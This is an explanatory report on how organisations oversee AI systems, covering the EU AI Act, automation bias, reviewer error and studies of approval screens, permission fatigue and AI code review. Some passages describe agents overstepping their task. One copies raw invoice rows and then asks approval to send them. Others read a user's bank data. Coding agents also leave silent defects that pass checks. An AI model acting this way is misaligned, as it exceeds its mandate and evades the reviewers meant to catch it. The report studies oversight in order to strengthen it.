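Controllability is only a prerequisite of human oversight, because a stop switch does nothing until somebody sees a reason to use it. An authorised program could also operate the switch. The retailer could have software pause its refund model whenever refunds reach twice the usual number for the hour. The software would react faster than any employee and would also work at night, so anyone who wants a person in the role has to explain what the person adds.

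### What can a person add?

Human oversight is thought necessary partly because technical safeguards always leave some risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists drift, power cuts, attacks that are hard to detect, unfair outcomes and privacy violations. The fact that risks remain doesn't mean that people can deal with them. If the insurer's web team redesigns the claim form and the repair estimate goes missing, a program that counts empty fields will catch the fault before a handler does. If a handler notices first, the team should write such a program so that nobody has to notice again. The team needs people mainly for faults that nobody has thought of yet.

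According to Manheim and Homewood, limits set in advance are enough on their own only if the designer has formalised every relevant scenario. Designers can't set limits for situations they haven't imagined, so somebody has to judge the cases those limits miss as they come up. The legal scholar Riikka Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, traces the idea that people should do this to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better. He credited people with judgement and improvisation, and machines with speed, computation and repetition. Lisanne Bainbridge gave a less flattering account in 1983, when she observed that automation leaves the operator with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate.

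But the person has to know when such a case has arrived. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists flawed assumptions about oversight, including the belief that a system will hand unusual cases to a human. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, so it couldn't alert the driver to the truck, and the crash was fatal.

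*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial remedy called conformal prediction. The model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If the triage model's set contained only "routine", the claim would go straight through, and if it contained both "routine" and "dispute", a person would decide. But the guarantee assumes that new claims resemble those the builder used to calibrate the method. It would be weakest after a kind of flood the insurer had never seen, when handlers would most need a warning.

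A person may also be able to judge what is fair or lawful in a particular case. Suppose a customer reports a burst pipe six weeks late because she was in hospital. The delay raises her score, and the form has no field for the reason, but a handler who reads her letter can allow for it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the same need in courts and welfare offices, where officials must treat everyone alike but also respond to individual circumstances. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, argues that a person's presence also matters in law because people who seek justice expect to meet somebody who can hear them and has some discretion.

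This argument seems right, but only if the overseer has information the model lacks and time to use it. A handler who sees only the score cannot correct for the hospital stay. Koulu cites Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that the apparent inefficiencies of court procedure create pauses in which judges can think. A team that builds a model to save time may remove the pauses its overseers need. Discretion also lets overseers act on their own prejudices. Green cites evidence that some American judges departed from risk scores more harshly for Black defendants than for white ones.

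The remaining argument is that somebody must be accountable for a harmful decision, because the law holds people and organisations liable, not models. But a person doesn't become responsible just by being present. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives the usual conditions for moral responsibility, which are that the person's actions led to the outcome and that she understood enough of the situation. It also reports that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had a meaningful choice.

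Organisations may blame such a person anyway. Madeleine Elish calls her a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Green's example is from Detroit, where police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the human investigation, as did the chief of police, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system. Accountability is therefore a reason to name someone with real power over the project. In the insurer's case, that is more likely to be the team leader than the handler who sees the score.

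### Where does control end and oversight begin?

Writers mean quite different things by oversight. Green uses the word only for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI used it much more broadly. According to Koulu, the paper's forms of oversight included constraints built into a system's design, such as one that makes a driverless car return control to its driver in certain situations.

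Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by timing and level. Control acts before or during operation and belongs to the day-to-day running of a system, while oversight either belongs to management and governance or comes after the event. For example, a cap on refunds would be control, and a monthly review of past refunds would be oversight. They build on research about company boards, which describes control as the capacity to start, limit or stop an action, and oversight as watching what others do. The distinction is useful because it shows that a review doesn't prevent future mistakes until somebody changes the threshold, the permissions or the model.

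However, Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person watches a system in real time and steps in when it goes wrong. This is hard to tell apart from control during operation. Their example is an automated production line with a human quality inspector. The inspector oversees the line if the two are treated as separate, but is part of the control if they are treated as a single system. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, as long as it states clearly how the supervision works.

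Gaube and colleagues define human oversight more broadly, as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

The rest of this report uses "human oversight" in this broader sense. It suits small teams, where the person who watches the refund figures often also pauses the model. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, she would be doing two separate jobs. Here, the pause and the refund cap are controls, and oversight consists of watching the figures, deciding what to do and using those controls.

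Gaube and colleagues say that oversight doesn't arise incidentally, and that an organisation has to designate and train people for it. A handler who happens to mention an odd score is helpful, but this isn't deliberate oversight, because nobody was relying on her to do it. By this standard, the triage model had no human oversight even while its builder was still on the claims team, because she was its overseer only by default.

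### Who oversees what?

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between the work an AI system helps with, which they call the task layer, and the work of overseeing it, which they call the oversight layer. Their example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The task layer includes the diagnosis, the tool, the radiologists or emergency doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols and IT systems. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The oversight layer has its own task of finding and correcting diagnostic errors and workflow faults. It also has its own staff, such as a senior radiologist who audits decisions and clinical safety officers who watch for drift. They may have software that records diagnoses for audit, and they need time and a way to reach the front-line radiologists.

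The oversight layer usually needs several kinds of oversight. The table shows the hospital's version of each and an equivalent for the triage model.

| Kind of oversight | In the hospital | For the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient | A senior handler sends a wrongly sorted claim back to the ordinary queue |
| Systemic | A designer watches for drift across many scans and retrains the model | The builder compares a month of scores with the outcomes and adjusts the threshold |
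| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | The central team follows up complaints and forbids the use of certain customer data |

Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as happening in real time, which fits poorly with an officer who acts on patient reports. The authority to enforce laws and contracts seems to set this kind of oversight apart.

All three kinds follow the same loop, in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. The loops also have to connect, because a radiologist who overrides false alarms without reporting them protects only her own patients. If she reports them, a clinical safety officer can check whether they are becoming more common. The hospital's radiology committee can then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions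 and inform the vendor.

A bottom-up project tends to start with real-time oversight at most. The claims handlers see individual claims and can ignore a score that makes no sense. An unregistered model gets no compliance oversight, and probably no one looks at the totals once the builder has left the team. Some harms show up only in the totals. For example, if the model sends customers from one district to the slow queue slightly too often, each score may look reasonable to the handler who sees it.

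One person can hold several of these roles, so the scheme can work for a team of four. The radiologist, for example, both uses the tool and oversees it. But a builder who does all the oversight herself is judging her own work.

The framework comes from a preprint, and the evidence for it is so far limited. The researchers filled in a template based on it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A small team could do the same exercise for its own project with little effort. But the researchers didn't measure whether harm became less likely or less severe, so the exercises don't show that the resulting oversight would be effective as the preprint defines it.

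### What does an overseer need?

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

An overseer has causal power if she can change the system or its effects. A worker next to a factory robot may need a stop button. The overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report problems to the provider. She has no causal power if the stop button is broken or everyone ignores her objections. EDPS illustrates the second problem with the exams regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

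Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did. The insurer's team leader doesn't need to understand the model's parameters, but before she switches it off she should know that finance uses the scores.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to her and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends changing the job so that it is stimulating and gives the overseer some autonomy.

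She also has to want to reduce the risk, which Sterz and colleagues call having fitting intentions. An employer can unintentionally weaken that motivation. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. If the retailer pays its reviewers by the number of refunds they clear, checking carefully lowers their pay.

The conditions describe a single overseer, which is a weakness when several people share the work. At the insurer, a handler who recognises a strange pattern may have to ask the team leader, who never sees the claims, to pause the model. Neither meets all four conditions, but together they could stop a fault if the handler can reach the team leader quickly. A better test would probably be whether the group meets all four and how long its members take to coordinate. That time counts towards the response time, which must stay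 below T_harm.

Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An organisation can use this as a simple test of its arrangements. If it would be unfair to blame the overseer for a failure because she couldn't have known about it or couldn't have stopped it, then she was not an effective safeguard either. An organisation that appoints such an overseer to take the blame therefore gets very little protection.

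### What do Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 14 mainly requires the provider, who develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation using it to implement.

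Article 14 also lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in the face of evidence that it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
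- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

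A bottom-up project can give one organisation both sets of duties, because the Act also treats an organisation as a provider if it develops a system for its own use. If a recruitment team builds a model to rank applicants, its employer must both meet the design requirements and appoint the overseers. The team may not know about either article. The insurer's triage model probably isn't high-risk, since the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

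The two articles match Sterz and colleagues' conditions fairly well. Authority and the stop procedure provide causal power, while training and an understanding of the system's limits provide epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias helps with self-control, although knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. Neither article deals directly with the overseer's intentions, so an organisation could appoint a trained and authorised person and still pay her to hurry. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that the Act assumes, without evidence, that oversight works, and that it leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight.

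### Can a required human become a formality?

Koulu warns that human oversight may turn into an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. She thinks lawmakers like oversight because it fits easily into existing procedures, where people already make the decisions, and because compliance is easy to check. However, a log showing that somebody clicked "approve" doesn't prove that she considered the case.

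The law can encourage empty oversight. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation might try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Under official guidance, a token gesture doesn't count, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

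Green found the same weakness across 41 policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input without precisely defining it. From the research available at the time, he concluded that people could not reliably do what the policies expected of them. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. If Green is right, requiring human oversight is harmful as well as ineffective, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and shifts the blame to the staff who operate it.

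Green's main legal example is State of Wisconsin v. Loomis (2016), in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, since a score that is not allowed to change any decision has no use. This slightly overstates the problem, because a score can be one factor among several and alter some sentences without dictating any. But he is right that the court relied on judges to correct a tool whose quality it doubted, without asking whether they could.

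Some of Green's objections would remain even if overseers were better. People who think the police shouldn't scan faces at all would still object if an officer caught every wrong match. Green also argues that an organisation should improve or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, instead of hiring someone to override it.

He would keep the overseers but put the burden of proof on the organisation. Before an agency uses an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, it should write a report explaining why the algorithm is appropriate and giving evidence that the proposed oversight works. The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who will do the job, and monitoring would continue after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. None of the policies he surveyed required anyone to test people and the algorithm together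 before deployment.

Manheim and Homewood reach a similar conclusion for AI systems in general. Stating that there is a human in the loop does not show that the supervision is meaningful, so the developer or user has to name the risk, the method and the ways in which the method could fail. They suggest a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists:

coverage × detection × remediation.

Coverage can be read as the share of decisions that reviewers check, detection as the share of errors in those decisions that they notice, and remediation as the share of noticed errors that they correct. Suppose the retailer's staff check 20 per cent of refunds at random, notice 60 per cent of the wrong ones they check, and correct 90 per cent of those in time. Oversight then removes about 11 per cent of the errors (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108). Even perfect detection would raise this only to 18 per cent,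 because 80 per cent of refunds go unchecked. The team can calculate coverage from its records, and could estimate detection by slipping refunds it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' queue.

Whether oversight succeeds depends on its purpose, and Gaube and colleagues describe increasingly demanding goals. The least demanding is for people to take over when the system fails. A harder one is for them to find its errors while it appears to be working, and the most demanding is for people and the system to do better together than either would alone. A team that has practised switching to manual refunds has good evidence that it can meet the first goal, but no evidence that it can meet the others.

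Green's full procedure would be too demanding for most bottom-up projects. A public review of every claims model would bring back the delays that led teams to avoid the central process, and Green proposes it only for sufficiently important decisions. Manheim and Homewood accept that some uses, such as a text adventure game, may need no oversight at all, if the developer can explain why. For the triage model, a page listing the overseer, the errors she should catch and the result of one test would probably be enough. If she misses most of these errors in the test, the insurer should not count her as a safeguard, and should either improve the model or go back to sorting claims by arrival time.

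## How well do people oversee automated systems?

Many overseers would probably fail such a test. Psychologists noticed the difficulty long before offices had machine learning. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the second part of Bainbridge's 1983 account of the work that automation leaves to people. As machines take over routine work, people become supervisors and lose the experience they need to step in when the machines fail. An operator who hasn't done the job by hand for a year has to take over when the machine can't do it, probably in difficult conditions.

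Supervising automated systems is also dull. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported experiments in which people watched a pointer for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps, and missed more of them after the first half hour. Later researchers found that people monitor automation less when it usually works. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both this complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention.

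An overseer can also make results worse. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen published an experiment in which laypeople saw a risk score and estimated how likely defendants were to miss their trial or get arrested before it. The participants' estimates were less accurate than the score alone. Gaube and colleagues cite this work as evidence that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases of its own.

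### Do people and AI do better together?

The largest body of evidence concerns people who work with an AI system on a shared task, such as a diagnosis. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual results), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation.

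People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed unaided people by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. Results also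 varied widely between experiments. Still, the pattern matches that of the 2024 analysis, although the two share almost no studies.

An organisation that only compares its staff with and without the model would therefore miss the problem. Suppose the insurer's handlers sort claims better with the triage scores than without them. The model might sort claims better still if nobody overrode its scores, but the insurer would find out only by testing the model alone. A better average would not settle whether to remove the handlers, because most overseers are there to prevent rare, serious harm, which an average can hide. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks, but this finding was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

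### How can a careful reviewer add errors?

An invented example shows how review can add more errors than it removes. One of the retailer's reviewers checks 400 refund decisions, of which four (1 per cent) are wrong. She catches half of the errors, so two remain. She also changes 2 per cent of the 396 correct decisions to wrong ones, which adds about eight. The retailer ends up with about 10 wrong decisions, compared with 4 if nobody had checked. Even if she had caught all four original errors, her changes would have left about eight wrong decisions.

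Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong before review, d the share of those errors that she catches, and w the share of correct decisions that she wrongly changes. The share that is wrong after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w.

Review reduces the number of errors only if this is less than e, which means that

w < ed / (1 − e).

The limit here is 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.5 per cent, so she can spoil no more than two of the 396 correct decisions. The limit is stricter for a more accurate system, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil.

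She would do better with fewer cases. If a program picks out 40 decisions that include three of the four errors, on average she catches 1.5 errors and wrongly changes 0.7 of the 37 correct decisions, so about 3.2 errors remain in the full 400. The break-even rate of wrongful changes rises to about 4 per cent.

The example treats all errors as equally bad. If she stops a £5,000 payment to a fraudster and wrongly delays eight refunds of £20, the retailer should still be better off. The example also leaves out the cost of her time and what happens after her decisions. Customers complain about refunds they didn't get but seldom about ones they shouldn't have had, so some of her mistakes would come back for correction. She might also report a pattern that lets the builder fix the model. In practice d and w are linked, since a more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also overturns more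 correct decisions. A team needs to measure both, which it can't do from a log of overrides unless somebody later establishes which overrides were right.

Reviewers often fail to catch errors for at least four reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The error may be invisible to them, their attention may fade, they may have lost the necessary skill, or they may not be free to act.

### When the error cannot be seen

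Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build small programs with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

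Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore learns very little by asking overseers whether they are sure. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair itself.

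An agent's error can also lie in an earlier step that the reviewer never sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing on the screen gives the reviewer a reason to refuse.

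They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
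| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing people more of the facts helped most, but it more than doubled the time they took. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

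Fewer than half of all requests in real work are unsafe. If only 4 in 400 were, and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those who saw the short description would approve about two unsafe requests and block 33 legitimate ones. Those who saw the consequence screen would approve one unsafe request and block 56 legitimate ones. The consequence screen may be worth using if the unsafe request would leak customer data, but somebody has to deal with the 23 extra refusals. People might also approve more readily if they rarely saw an unsafe request.

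In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a redesigned display for an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions and do errands. The new display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The 12 participants found errors faster than with the old display (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These effect sizes are rough because there were so few participants. In an earlier round of the study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a tidy account of the agent's steps can mislead people as well as inform them.

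Explanations have a similarly mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A handler can check a note that says "the customer's policy ended on 3 March" by looking up the date, but she can't check a coloured chart of the model's most important inputs that way. The *AutoAnalysis* data also link explanations to larger gains over unaided people, but those gains may have come from following good advice more often rather than catching more of the AI's errors.

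*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot reliably catch agents' errors from the outputs alone, so people need to supervise agents while they run. The invoice example supports this, because the final request showed no sign of the error. However, live supervision requires someone to pay continuous attention.

### When attention fades

Trusting a system too much leads people to follow wrong advice or to miss problems that the system didn't flag. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

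Even a little extra work seems to discourage people from correcting automated systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. A refund screen with one button to accept a decision but a form to change it would discourage corrections in the same way, and a small team could fix it in an afternoon.

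*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In many of the nine, paid online workers did tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that didn't find it. Overseers of bottom-up projects usually know the work, so they may be less prone to the bias, but the mammogram result shows that expertise doesn't fully prevent it.

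In the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and over the whole experiment a visible failure made no difference to later detection. If the effect is real, it wears off almost at once, so an incident last month is unlikely to keep reviewers alert.

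A better-supported remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. However, this uses up the time the system was meant to save. An insurer would gain little from a model if its claims handlers had to sort every claim before seeing the model's score, though it could ask them to do this for a small sample. Seeing the AI's opinion first can also help. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial in which doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

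The evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed, so giving reviewers more time may not help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, concludes from earlier work that the effect may depend on the task.

AI agents wear out users' attention by repeatedly asking for permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that their reliance on repeated approval creates a high risk of fatigue, which makes people ignore warnings or grant too much access. Some users stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that automatic approval had contributed to the problem in 80 of them. Some of these users faced hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep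 working. Such approval looks like trust, which is a reason not to let software learn a user's permissions from past approvals.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether fewer prompts would improve oversight. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

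One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven overreaching actions. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participants. These participants saw fewer prompts, and a much higher proportion of them were for overreaching actions, but they blocked only 53.9 per cent of those actions. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, and their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's (95 per cent interval 8 to 32). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through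 in this group.

The experiment is weaker than these figures suggest. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. Some of the overreach was mild. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have thought this was helpful. The exercise took about 11 minutes, which is too short for the fatigue that builds up over weeks to appear. The experiment does show that cutting the number of prompts is not enough to make people refuse more of the bad ones. If an action should never happen, the team is safer removing the agent's permission than asking someone about it each time.

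### When skill is lost

Skill in the task seems to matter more than experience with the AI tool. In the coding experiment, participants who called themselves beginners in Python resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

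The insurer's handlers start with an advantage because they sorted claims by hand for years before the triage model existed. New staff who learn the job with the model's scores will not have that practice. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent research on office work with language models, in which people given fluent assistance felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". Bainbridge expected this loss of skill, though the remark is an impression and not a measurement.

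Sometimes the overseer never had the skill to override the system. EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system could push the aircraft's nose down. EDPS attributes the pilots' struggle to override it partly to limited transparency and inadequate training. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board.

Feedback may improve oversight. Halfway through the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three programs had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28 per cent to 51 per cent. There was no comparison group without feedback, so practice with the tasks may explain some or all of the improvement. Participants became no better at judging when they were wrong. Regular work without the tool is the natural remedy for lost skill, but none of the experiments here tested it because none lasted long enough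 for anyone to lose a skill.

### When the overseer may not act

A skilled and attentive overseer can still leave an error uncorrected. She may lack formal power, as Ofqual's advisers did, or be afraid to use the power she has. According to EDPS, operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences for themselves if it turns out to be right. Following a score is safer for operators because they can cite it if the decision proves wrong, whereas they can defend an override only with their own judgement.

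In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias, but officers would have behaved the same way if they had doubted the tool and worried about having to justify a release. Training might correct automation bias, but it would not help an officer who already sees the tool's error and expects trouble for overriding it.

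Laboratory experiments are badly suited to studying the fear of overriding, because participants in the approval studies could press "deny" without annoying a manager or missing a target. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) complains more broadly that research on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, or of arguments without data. Real overseers may do better than the participants because they care about the outcome, or worse because refusing has consequences for them. None of the experiments described here tested a remedy for this fear, such as a written promise not to penalise anyone for a reasonable override. An organisation that makes such a promise should still check whether people use it.

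### What happens to review when output doubles?

Reviewers can also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the software, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the main version. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year.

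The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled.

The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share people approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

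The percentages understate the change because the total grew. Assuming they start from the same early-2025 baseline as the volume, people commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests at the start and never looked at 11. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100. People commented on about 65 of them, two thirds more than at the start, and never looked at about 99, nine times as many as at the start.

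He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, because someone would have had to undo obviously broken software.

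The nearly flat rates don't show that the software was as good as before. The merge rate partly measures how strict reviewers are, so it can hold steady while quality falls if review becomes more lenient. It also drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, so the share of proposals left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. A revert occurs only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. Neither rate measures undiscovered faults, service failures, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

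The data can't rule out a less worrying explanation. The reviews that disappeared may never have caught many defects, in which case the company lost little by dropping them. To find out, the company would have to know how many defects its reviewers used to catch.

One company with unlimited AI budgets is not typical, and evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI software projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.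 Changes from developers with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, although newcomers' work presumably needs more.

A small team has less room to adapt than the software company did. If the retailer's refund volume doubles and its reviewers have no more hours, the share they can check falls from 20 to 10 per cent. By Manheim and Homewood's measure, oversight then removes about 5 per cent of the errors instead of 11. If the reviewers try to keep up by reading twice as fast, they will probably miss more of the errors in the refunds they check. He and his colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without a human reviewer. A claims team could let its agent send routine acknowledgements unread and keep the reviewer's hours for letters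 that refuse a payment.

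## How can an organisation find its projects and decide how closely to watch each?

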